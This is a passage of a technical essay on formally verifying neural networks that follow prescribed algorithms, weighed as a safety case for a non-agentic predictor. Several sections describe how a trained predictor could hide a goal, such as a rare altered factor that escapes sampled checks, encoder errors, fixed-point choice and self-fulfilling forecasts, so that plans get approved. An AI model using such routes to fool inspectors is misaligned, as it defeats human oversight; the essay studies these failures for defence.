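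Sambharya and colleagues do this for realistic solvers. For each of the solver's steps, training sets a step size and a momentum value, which determines how much of the previous movement carries over. A separate optimisation problem finds the solver's worst possible result, after a fixed number of steps, on any function of a given type. The size of this problem does not depend on the number of unknowns. The training loss includes the worst-case result, so training favours solvers with a good worst case. Ten training problems were enough in every experiment, although each problem had at least 500 unknowns. In most experiments, the guarantee covered all possible values of the problem's parameters.

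A certificate for the whole run also allows individual steps that increase the error. In the example, when $a$ is 4, the step of size 0.69 makes the error 76% larger, and the step of size 0.28 then removes most of the error. Requiring every layer to make progress on every problem would forbid this, even though the result after two steps is better.

The price of covering a whole type of function is that the bound can be pessimistic for the problems an engineer actually has. Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, look for the worst case within one specific family of problems. They write every step of the algorithm as a constraint and ask a solver to maximise the size of the last step, which is a measure of the remaining error:

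$$\text{maximise}\ \ \|H(s^K-s^{K-1})\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad s^{k+1}=T(s^k,x)\ \text{ for every } k .$$

Here $T$ is one step of the algorithm, $s^k$ is its state after $k$ steps, $H$ is a scaling matrix, and $x$ ranges over every problem in the family. Most steps are linear. Soft thresholding, the nonlinear part of ISTA, has three cases for each entry, which can be above the threshold, below the negative of the threshold, or in between. Two yes-or-no variables encode which case applies.

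For sparse recovery with 20 unknowns, 40 steps of ISTA involve 800 soft-thresholding operations, each with three cases, which gives $3^{800}$ combinations. The solver rules out most of them in large groups. In its plain form, it could not get beyond 15 steps in two hours. Ranjan and colleagues reached 40 steps, partly by using convergence theory to limit how far each step can move. Their worst-case error bounds were about a hundred times tighter than those from the more general method. *Verification of Sequential Convex Programming for Parametric Non-convex Optimization* (2025) extends exact verification to some non-convex problems, for which no general worst-case guarantees exist.

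Ranjan and colleagues verified classical algorithms, not trained networks. But a LISTA layer is also a linear map followed by soft thresholding, so the same kind of constraint can describe it. In the earlier two-variable example, a test on signals like $(1, 0)$ did not reveal the altered threshold. A verifier that searched all signals of length 1 for a large error would find one like $(0.6, 0.8)$. With freely learned weights, however, the solver could no longer use the bounds from convergence theory. Ranjan and colleagues could verify tens of steps of a known algorithm, but they note that general trained networks with tens of layers remain challenging to verify.

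### Graphs of any size

Every problem so far has a fixed number of inputs, but a graph network accepts graphs of any size. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that this can make verification impossible, not just slow. They considered networks that compute one answer for a whole graph by summing over its nodes. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every such network, whether some graph makes it output zero.

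Their proof starts from a puzzle that the logician Emil Post studied in the 1940s. Each tile has a word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and there are unlimited copies of each tile. The aim is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same thing. With the tiles

$$\frac{aab}{aa},\qquad \frac{b}{abb},\qquad \frac{ba}{bb},$$

the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, because both rows spell $aabbaaabb$. Post proved that no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

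Sälzer and Lange turn each set of tiles into a network. A proposed solution becomes a graph in which one chain of nodes spells the top row, another spells the bottom row, and links between them mark where each tile starts. Whether the solution is valid depends on conditions that each node can check from its own label and its neighbours' labels. ReLU units can test these conditions. For example,

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x-m)-\max(0,x-m-1)\big)$$

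is zero if $x$ is at most $m$ and positive otherwise. Since no test gives a negative result, violations at different nodes cannot cancel out. The sum over the graph is zero only if every node passes, which means that the graph describes a valid solution. An algorithm that could decide whether any graph gives zero would therefore also solve Post's puzzle.

A program can still search through larger and larger graphs, and it will eventually find a bad one if one exists. If there is none, the search never ends, so the program can never certify that the network is safe. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all networks, but not a proof for one particular network.

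Verification becomes possible again if the network gives an answer for one node and the number of neighbours per node is limited. With $k$ layers, the answer depends only on nodes within $k$ links and is the same as the network's answer on some tree of depth $k$. There are finitely many tree shapes, and on each one the graph network becomes an ordinary ReLU network that a verifier can check. This can still be impractical because the trees grow quickly. With at most three neighbours per node and two layers, the largest tree has 10 nodes, but with ten neighbours and five layers it has 73,811. The number of layers also has to be fixed, whereas a neural algorithmic reasoner usually runs for more steps on larger graphs.

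Sälzer and Lange also found that the problem becomes undecidable again if the inputs must contain a node linked to all the others, since that node can be used to check the whole graph. Designers often add such a node, such as the virtual node in the insertion-sort network.

The impossibility proof treats numbers as exact, but real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes the problem decidable, even for networks that sum over the whole graph. However, the problem is among the hardest in the class NEXPTIME, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. If the number of nodes is limited, the problem is only roughly as hard as verifying ordinary ReLU networks.

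Practical tools mostly avoid the problem by starting from one known graph and checking small changes to it. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents an exact verifier that handles changes to both the nodes' data and the links, and was tested on three-layer networks. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) covers only added and removed links. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict the state of electric power grids. Its method passes a whole set of possible measurements through the network at once. It computes the effect of linear operations on this set exactly, but may make the set slightly too large at each ReLU. If every output in the final set is acceptable,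 the property holds. If some are not, the cause may be a real fault or only the overestimate. These proofs don't apply to graphs that differ greatly from the starting graph.

### Checking every case of a discrete network

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could verify their discrete network for graphs of any size by checking every possible transition. The insertion-sort network in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* can almost be verified the same way. The count below follows from the paper's equations, though the paper does not give it.

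A small trained gate on each link decides whether a number moves to the neighbouring position. Its only inputs are the states of the two positions and one bit that records which number is larger. With six possible states, that makes $6\times6\times2=72$ cases. An inspector can run the gate on all 72 and compare the results with insertion sort. The gate should open in only four cases, which cover both directions of a swap and both states that can mark the item being moved. If the two numbers are equal, one of the gates opens unnecessarily, but it only replaces a number with an equal one. Since the gate has no other inputs, this check covers lists of every length.

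The network updates each position's state from its current state and those of its two neighbours, which gives $6^3=216$ combinations. But the update also uses the virtual node's summary of the whole list, a vector of continuous numbers. The summary is a weighted average over all links, so it depends on how many links of each kind there are. It can take only finitely many values for lists of any one length, but the number of values has no limit across all lengths, so a finite check can't cover every case.

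It would succeed if the designers reduced the summary to a single bit that records whether the current insertion has ended. The update would then have $216\times2=432$ cases, plus 72 for the two ends of the list, where a position has only one neighbour. The bit would also have to be correct. Each link could signal whether it is making a swap, which takes another 72 cases to check, and the insertion would continue if any link signalled a swap. The check would also have to confirm that the network always moves to one of the six allowed states, because its four-bit codes can also represent ten others. Fewer than 700 short runs, together with an ordinary proof that these rules sort a list, would then establish that the network sorts lists of any length, whereas the published tests stop at 128 numbers.

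### Stating the property

Each of these proofs starts from a property written as a condition on inputs and outputs. Ranjan and colleagues require the remaining error to stay below a limit. The insertion-sort gate is checked against a list of 72 correct answers. Chernobrovkin and colleagues use a formal language that can express conditions such as "everything the network recognises as a dog is an animal". A proof establishes only the condition as written, so a network that called every cat a dog could still satisfy this condition, because cats are animals.

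Both halves of such a condition are hard to write for a general predictor. On a power grid, the relevant inputs are all measurements within a certain distance of the recorded ones. There is no comparable way to describe every question a person might ask LawZero's Predictor. The obvious condition on the output is that it should be close to the true posterior, but nobody can compute that posterior except in small problems.

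If the network has a prescribed algorithm, that algorithm can supply the condition for premise 2, which is that each layer must turn one state of the algorithm into the next. Premise 3 has no such ready-made condition. Suppose a predictor gives a 30% chance that a bank will fail. It may have calculated this from the bank's accounts, or an inner optimiser may have chosen 30% because a higher number would start a run on the bank. The input and output are the same in both cases. "Has no goals" describes why the network gives an answer, so a verifier can't test it until someone translates it into a condition on what the network computes, such as how its answers to several related inputs must compare.

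## From a known algorithm to the absence of goals

Premise 3 is that if a trained network carries out its prescribed algorithm at every step, it selects no output for its effects. The operations in belief propagation seem to strongly support this, because they only multiply and add scores, and no step depends on what a reader will do with the result. But this argument doesn't cover what the network learns in training, which includes most of the numbers that go into those operations and often other parts of the network.

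### Optimisers that are not agents

Many prescribed algorithms are optimisers, which seems to conflict with having no goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. People chose the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap is not an optimiser because it does no searching itself.

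ISTA fits this definition fairly well. It moves through possible signals towards one with a low LASSO score, $\tfrac12\|x-Hs\|_2^2+\rho\|s\|_1$, and the quantities that define the score, $H$ and $\rho$, appear in every layer. An unrolled ISTA network therefore arguably contains an optimiser by design. But the score depends only on the measurement $x$ and the estimate $s$, so it isn't affected by what people do after seeing the estimate, such as a surgeon operating because of a reconstructed image.

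Knowing whether a network contains a search is not enough to tell whether it has goals in the world. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt and has to steer as it goes. Demski points out that the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but leaves out controllers that steer without searching, such as thermostats and plants. A chess program does both, since it searches through many moves to play a single game.

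A predictor could be a controller without searching or representing an objective, so an inspector who looked only for an internal search would miss it. Suppose a network reports each day the chance that a bank will fail, and lowers the figure by one percentage point for every million that customers withdrew the day before. Customers are calmer when the figure is low, so this rule tends to keep money in the bank, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm.

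### What a test of goals can measure

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had other effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the mouse instead slipped three times in four, going left would get the cheese 70% of the time, and a mouse that knew this would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

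The two-variable belief propagation example can serve as a test case. Let A's second state mean that a plan is dangerous, and B's second state mean that an alarm has sounded. When the alarm sounds, belief propagation raises the probability of danger from 30% to 77%. Suppose a guardrail blocks every plan whose reported probability of danger is above 50%, and someone then reverses the rule so that only those plans go ahead. An honest predictor still reports 77%, because nothing about the plan or the alarm has changed. A predictor that was trying to get the plan approved, and knew which rule was in force, would report a low probability under the first rule and a high one under the second.

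A trained network with frozen weights can pass this test simply because it cannot adapt, even if training selected its weights for their effects. The rule about the bank passes for this reason. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone converts to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. An inspector therefore needs to find out whether training would have produced a different predictor if the predictions had had different effects, and cannot do so from the algorithm alone.

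MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach and score behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is higher the better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For a single choice $D$ made after seeing $S$, it is

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)\big]-\log\frac{1}{|D|},$$

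where $|D|$ is the number of options and $\pi_\beta$ is a model agent that picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\times\text{expected utility}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how competent the model agent is. If a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time, the best model agent predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options.

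A system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot influence, so a predictor whose answers nobody sees scores zero. But useful predictors do influence outcomes. Suppose half of all plans are dangerous, a predictor flags exactly those plans, and a guardrail stops whatever it flags. This honest predictor gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of stopping dangerous plans and letting the others through. Honesty and pursuit of that goal lead to the same behaviour here, so no score based on behaviour alone could tell them apart, but reversing the guardrail so that it stops only the plans the predictor doesn't flag could distinguish them.

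The measure can also be too low. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may strongly pursue a variable nobody thought to measure, and that a lack of evidence for goals is not evidence that there are none. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes a weaker signal as systems get more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it.

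MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which variables it pursues, and that this finding would be more reliable in new situations than a behavioural score. If the network was built to follow a known algorithm, an inspector starts with part of that work done. In exact belief propagation, the answer depends only on the factors' tables and the observations. If none of those depends on how people will react to the answer, then the answer doesn't either. This is a good argument for premise 3, and the objections to it all concern the condition that the tables and observations don't depend on people's reactions.

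### Correct inference from a false factor

In the alarm example, the link factor contains the number 0.8, the chance that the alarm sounds when a plan is dangerous. If training had left 0.1 there instead, the alarm would seem equally likely to sound for dangerous and safe plans, so the link would send A the message (0.1, 0.1). Multiplying by the prior would give (0.07, 0.03). The reported chance of danger would then be 30% instead of 77%, and the guardrail would let the plan through.

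The messages are at a fixed point, the graph is a tree, and a verifier that checked every step against belief propagation would find no errors. But faithful execution guarantees only that the answer follows from the factors, which encode the network's knowledge of the world. If something chose that 0.1 to get plans approved, the network would be pursuing a goal through correct inference.

The best reply is that people can check the factors, because each is small and has a stated meaning. An inspector could count how often the alarm had sounded for dangerous plans and compare that rate with 0.1. Ordinary training would also correct the number, because giving the alarm a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.8 adds 1.36 to the average logarithmic loss on dangerous plans.

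Both parts of this reply work only if the factor is a fixed table. Nobody could write out such tables for everything a general predictor must reason about, so a network would probably have to compute each factor's scores from a description of the situation. That network could return 0.8 for almost every plan and 0.1 for a few. If it returned 0.1 for one dangerous plan in a million, the average loss on dangerous plans would rise by only 0.0000014, and a random sample of its tables would almost certainly not include the exception.

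### Calculation outside the readable part

The altered factor is part of the factor graph, but other learned parts of these networks are not. Neural algorithmic reasoners have an encoder and a decoder, and some belief propagation networks add learned corrections to their messages. Any of these can change the answer even when the rest of the network follows the algorithm correctly.

| What changes in the alarm example | Reported chance of danger |
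|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% |
| The link factor's 0.8 becomes 0.1 | 30% |
| A correction adds 1 to the first entry of the link's message | 24% |
| The encoder records the alarm as silent | 9% |

An error in the encoder does the most damage, even though it leaves every factor correct. It is also the hardest error to rule out, because turning a page of text into "the alarm sounded" takes a large network that doesn't follow a prescribed algorithm.

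Designers can reduce the problem by making the encoder produce output that people can check. LawZero's contextualisation step would do this, since a person can compare each rewritten statement with its named source. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also argue that an explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion will give inconsistent probabilities, which the training loss penalises. But the paper lists only requirements for contextualisation, not a finished method. Any network that does the rewriting would need a separate argument that it has no goals, and prescribing the inference algorithm for a later step does not provide one.

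### Choosing among several correct answers

A network can also influence the result without any false number or hidden calculation. For example, suppose four yes-or-no variables have a link between every pair, and each link scores agreement 0.9 and disagreement 0.1. With no other evidence, the correct probability of "yes" is 50% for every variable. Belief propagation has a fixed point at 50%, but the loops create two more, one where every variable has a 99.8% probability of "yes" and one where every variable has a 0.2% probability.

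BPNN-D, the network with a learned damping operator, has the same fixed points as belief propagation. Its learned operator could lead the messages to 99.8% in one case and 0.2% in another, and both would pass a check that the messages have settled. Kuck and colleagues found that training used this freedom helpfully, but their theorem doesn't rule out harmful uses.

A fairly good reply to this objection is to take the choice away from the learned part. A program can run the network from several starting points and withhold the answer if the results differ, or it can always use ordinary damping from a uniform start. Both methods make the choice explicit, so an inspector can read it, though neither guarantees a correct answer.

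LawZero faces a related problem with forecasts that affect what they predict. Suppose customers leave their money in a bank if the published chance of failure is below 20%, and the true chance is then 5%. At 20% or above they rush to withdraw it, and the true chance becomes 90%. Publishing 5% and publishing 90% are both accurate. Bengio and colleagues require a published figure $q$ to satisfy

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \operatorname{do}(\widetilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big),$$

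which means that $q$ is still the Predictor's estimate of $y$ once it takes the publication of $q$ into account. Several values may satisfy this, or none. When there are several, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses among them by audited rules, for instance by taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. The separation is important, because a learned component that made this choice could decide whether the bank survives without ever publishing an inaccurate forecast.

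### Planning with the same operations

The layout of a message-passing network does not reveal whether it is predicting or planning. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, works out how good each action is by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available afterwards, and repeats this until the values settle. Its layout is the same as Bellman–Ford's, with rewards in place of road lengths and a maximum in place of a minimum. A softer version, which MacDermott and colleagues use to build their model agents, is closer still to belief propagation. If each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a definite next state $s'$, and $U$ is the immediate reward, the soft value $Q$ satisfies

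$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)}=e^{\beta U(s)}\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s',a')} ,$$

which is a score multiplied by a sum of incoming numbers, just like a factor's message. A network that performs belief propagation would therefore be planning if its factors held exponentiated rewards instead of probabilities. An inspector has to know what the factors stand for, and not just which operations the network applies to them.

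### The same design with a different training signal

A design also leaves open what training rewards. Neural algorithmic reasoners usually learn by copying an algorithm's intermediate states, which gives them no reason to care about results. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, trained them by reinforcement learning instead. They treat the run of an algorithm as a series of moves. The network looks at the graph and the algorithm's current state and selects a node, and a fixed rule then performs the algorithm's basic update on that node. If $J$ measures the quality of a solution, the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

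$$J(s')-J(s),$$

so the rewards for a whole run add up to the total improvement. The network can still learn by imitating a known algorithm, but it can also learn from the rewards alone. Schutz and colleagues can therefore apply the method to problems for which nobody has a good algorithm to copy, although the results vary more from one training run to the next.

These networks are no more agents in the wider world than ISTA is, because $J$ depends only on a graph inside the computer. But the graph network would work just as well if $J$ measured how many users accepted a forecast, or how much money stayed in a bank. The architecture would be the same, and any theorem that holds for all values of the weights would still apply. Premise 3 therefore needs a separate argument about training.

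### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's safety case is about how the network is trained and makes no assumption about the steps inside it. Its main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which ignores the effects of the network's predictions. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the loss, the rule that updates the weights, and the choice among saved versions of the network. The choice among versions is easy to overlook, but if engineers tested two versions on the public and kept the one with fewer errors, they would favour a version that made self-fulfilling forecasts.

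*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on the same programme, adds that anticipated effects must be excluded as well as actual ones. Otherwise, a network that could model its own influence might learn to bias its predictions to make later errors smaller. Observations made after deployment can be used in a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

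The July 2026 paper turns this requirement into mathematics by shuffling possible futures. A shuffle $\sigma$ rearranges the ways the future could go, but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for every fair coin that people will toss after training is an example. The training objective $J$ is invariant if

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

for every Predictor $Q$ and every shuffle, where $\sigma Q$ is the same Predictor with the futures relabelled. An objective that favoured Predictors for making a coin land heads would fail, because the swap would change their scores. The updates have to satisfy a similar condition. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is itself invariant, since it depends only on the prior and on data from the past.

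They also work through a case where accuracy gives no protection. A number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could push the number towards 5 by publishing 75% whenever it was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. An invariant Predictor cannot do this, because reflecting the futures around zero would turn it into one that pushes towards −5. But invariance allows a Predictor to push the number towards 0, because reflection leaves that behaviour unchanged. Bengio and colleagues state this limitation, and add that the protection from invariance depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

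Invariance is a property of the training process, and most Predictors produced partway through training will not have it. It is also hard to test from the outside, as the paper acknowledges. Invariance still addresses the problem Kenton and colleagues raised about frozen systems, because it concerns how training would respond if the predictions had different effects.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

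Removing the reward for causing outcomes does not prove that training will never produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability of such an accident. They fix a harmful event and call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. They then prove that at every step of training

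$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

Both terms rely on sorting all Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Among networks with random initial weights, some fraction in each band is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a billion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

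The proof takes only a few lines. In every band the dangerous fraction is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the same bound holds for the average over all bands. It is harder to show that both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for this instead of proofs.

They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. Bengio gives a similar example from Go. If only one move in a hundred is good at each of 100 turns, random play finds a winning line with probability $10^{-200}$.

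The intuition depends heavily on errors being independent, although the theorem does not assume this and the paper presents the chatbot figure as an illustration. Errors in a trained network are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all the answers. In the alarm example, changing 0.8 to 0.1 makes the predictor wrong about every dangerous plan that sets off the alarm. A single wrong number, which is not especially rare, can therefore produce ten thousand such errors. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk in an appendix, where they say that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that many equally accurate Predictors share.

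The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ relies on consequence-invariance. Since no training signal favours harm, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger were accidentally linked to something the signal does depend on, such as accuracy or coherence. The argument is plausible for harms that have nothing to do with prediction. It is less clear for an inner optimiser, which might be a compact way to predict well and so turn up more often than its initial rarity suggests. Bengio and colleagues do not rule this out, and the theorem requires only that some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists.

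Nobody can calculate either term in practice. Networks with random weights almost never have a low loss, so sampling them gives no information about the low-loss bands where training ends up. Bengio and colleagues propose trying to refute the claim by searching a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. Such a search could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is not small if it found many of them, but it could not show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

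The theorem is also limited to harm from goals that arise inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. They assume that nobody rigged the prior or the data, and that the exact posterior would itself be safe with the guardrail in place. The last assumption is substantial, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a harmful plan. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under the stated conditions, but presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

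### Could a prescribed algorithm tighten the bound?

A prescribed algorithm restricts which Predictors training can produce, so it might seem to leave fewer dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues do not derive this, and the argument that follows is an inference from their theorem.

A stricter design lowers $R_{\text{shell}}$, the fraction of Predictors in a band that are dangerous, only if it removes a larger share of the dangerous Predictors than of the harmless ones. Suppose a band contains a million Predictors, of which ten are dangerous. If a stricter design leaves 1,000 of them, including five of the dangerous ones, the number of dangerous Predictors halves, but the fraction rises from one in 100,000 to one in 200.

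Prescribing a known algorithm could even weaken the paper's main argument for rarity, which relies on the large number of ways a Predictor can be wrong. In the simplest version of that argument, a Predictor's errors form an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. The Predictor is dangerous if, say, at least half of the arrow's squared length lies in the $m$ dimensions that matter for the harm. With $d=1{,}000$ and $m=10$, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about $10^{-350}$ on the probability of this. If a prescribed algorithm cut $d$ to 100 and left $m$ at 10, the bound would be about $10^{-11}$. Cutting $m$ to 1 as well would lower it to about $10^{-35}$, which is still far weaker than the bound without the prescribed algorithm.

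A prescribed algorithm can also help by making dangerous errors raise the loss. In the alarm example, suppose training sets only two numbers, the chance that the alarm sounds for a dangerous plan and the chance that it sounds for a safe one. If each can be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, there are 81 possible predictors. The true values are 0.8 and 0.1. After an alarm, 66 of the 81 predictors give less than a 50% chance of danger, so they would let the plan through. But all 66 have an average loss at least 0.1 above the best possible when predicting the alarm. An engineer who measured the loss accurately could therefore reject all of them without estimating $R_{\text{shell}}$.

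This works because the same two numbers determine every answer, so the predictor cannot understate one particular danger without getting other answers wrong. Nerem and colleagues prove a much stronger result of this type for Bellman–Ford, showing that a low enough loss on a few small graphs rules out any other procedure. In the bound, such a design makes the dangerous fraction zero in the lowest-loss bands, whatever its value in the other bands.

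The advantage shrinks as the designer gives the network more freedom. If a large network computes the alarm's two numbers separately for each plan, it can make an exception for one plan in a million while barely increasing its loss, so the low-loss bands again contain dangerous Predictors. The inference that follows may still be exact belief propagation. But $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then depend mainly on the network that produces the factors, and the prescribed algorithm gives no reason to expect either to be small for that network.

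## What capability is lost and gained

Premise 4, that a network with a prescribed algorithm can be capable enough to be useful, holds best when engineers understand the problem. In those cases, these networks often do very well, sometimes with a tiny fraction of the usual number of weights. They tend to fall behind ordinary networks as the task gets closer to open-ended prediction, and the designs that catch up mostly do so by prescribing less of the algorithm.

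### Fewer weights, less data and less computation

Shlezinger and colleagues compared four unrolled designs. When the description of the problem was correct, the network with 30 trained parameters did about as well as the one with ten million. When the description was noisy, all four still beat the classical solver, but the largest network started from the faulty description and had trouble moving away from it. The study measures the benefit of giving an unrolled network more freedom, but it did not include an unstructured network, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by using an unrolled design.

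The 30-number network performed best when its layers were trained one at a time and then fine-tuned together, and poorly when it was trained on its final output alone. As with DeepSIC, layer-by-layer training keeps the intermediate estimates meaningful, although the fine-tuning can undo some of that.

Having fewer weights reduces the need for data. For one class of unrolled networks for sparse recovery, Shlezinger and colleagues report a bound on how much worse the error can be on new signals than on the training signals. It grows in proportion to

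$$\sqrt{\frac{P\log K}{N}},$$

where $P$ is the number of learned parameters, $K$ the number of layers and $N$ the number of training examples. A network with a hundredth of the parameters therefore needs a hundredth of the examples for the same bound. Another analysis in their survey found smaller error bounds for unrolled networks than for ordinary ReLU networks, but the difference shrinks as the training set grows. A general predictor would train on an enormous amount of text, so it might gain little from this advantage.

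Unrolled networks can also save computation within each step. Avrahami, Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding with Approximated Computations for Rapid Optimization*, replaced the expensive parts of some steps, such as matrix inversions, with cheap approximations. To compensate, they let training choose a separate step size for every entry of the estimate. If $g_i$ is the slope of the objective in entry $i$ and $\eta_i$ is that entry's step size, a small step changes the objective by about

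$$-\sum_i\eta_i\,g_i^2 ,$$

so the step still leads downhill if every $\eta_i$ is positive. On two problems, this reduced computation by a factor of more than 1,000 and kept the results competitive. The saving is relative to the full classical solver, which an unstructured network might also beat on speed.

On fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain MRI scans, an unrolled network from 2020 called the End-to-End Variational Network outperformed the U-Net, a standard unstructured image network that does not repeatedly compare its output with the scanner's measurements. An MRI scanner records an image's frequencies one group at a time, so skipping most of them shortens the scan. In a typical unrolled network, each layer corrects the image to agree with the recorded frequencies, and a small network then removes artefacts. The comparison with the measurements is the readable part of the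 unrolled network, but it puts little constraint on the frequencies the scanner skipped, so what appears there depends largely on the learned part.

### CRATE against standard transformers

Image recognition is a harder test for CRATE, a transformer derived from an objective that favors compact and sparse tokens, because nobody can write down what makes a photograph show a dog.

After training on ImageNet, a CRATE model with 22.8 million weights correctly names the object in 70.8% of photographs, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22.1 million. The derived design loses little accuracy at this size, but enlarging CRATE to 77.6 million weights raises its accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 71.3%.

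*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this, called CRATE-α. It changes the part of each layer that makes tokens sparse. In the original, this part takes one ISTA step with a square dictionary, which has an eighth as many weights as the corresponding part of a standard transformer. CRATE-α makes three changes:

- It uses a dictionary with four times as many columns and takes two ISTA steps. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points.
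- It uses a separate learned dictionary to turn the sparse code back into a token, for another 2.0 points.
- It adds the result to the old token instead of replacing it, for another 0.7 points.

The change that brought the biggest gain, a larger dictionary, is consistent with the derivation because it still defines a LASSO problem. The other two changes depart from the derivation. A sparse code records how much of each dictionary column a token contains, so multiplying the code by the same dictionary approximately rebuilds the token, but the derivation doesn't specify what multiplying it by a different matrix produces.

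The changes also bring the layer much closer to a standard transformer. The first ISTA step starts from zero, so if CRATE-α stopped there, it would turn a token $z$ into

$$z+\hat D\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta D^{\top}z-\eta\lambda\big),$$

where $D$ and $\hat D$ are the two dictionaries. This is an ordinary two-layer perceptron added to its input, with $\eta D$ and $\hat D$ as its weights and a fixed offset of $-\eta\lambda$. What remains of the sparse-coding algorithm is the second ISTA step and the tie between the weights of the two steps.

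With these changes and a larger training set, CRATE-α reached 81.2% at the Base size, compared with 84.0% for a standard transformer in the same size class. A larger version that divided images into smaller patches reached 85.1%. At the largest size tested, a standard vision transformer still did better.

The difference is clearer on text. GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, had a loss of 2.85 on held-out web text, while a CRATE-α with 120 million had 3.14. The gap of 0.29 means CRATE-α gave the correct next token about 25% less probability on average (geometric mean). CRATE-α's training stopped at 55% of the planned length, so the final gap might be smaller. But GPT-2 is tiny and old by current standards, so this is weak evidence that a derived transformer could match a modern language model.

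### Decoding noisy messages

Error correction is the best place to compare belief propagation with transformers, because researchers have built strong decoders of both kinds. They usually report the difference between decoders in decibels. A decoder with a 0.3 dB gain over another needs about 7% less signal power to reach the same error rate.

In *Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer*, Lau, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that beat 20 iterations of belief propagation by about 0.2 dB on 128-bit messages. On 408-bit and 816-bit messages, every transformer they tested was clearly worse than belief propagation. The paper suggests that the transformers' vectors were too short to capture the structure of the longer codes.

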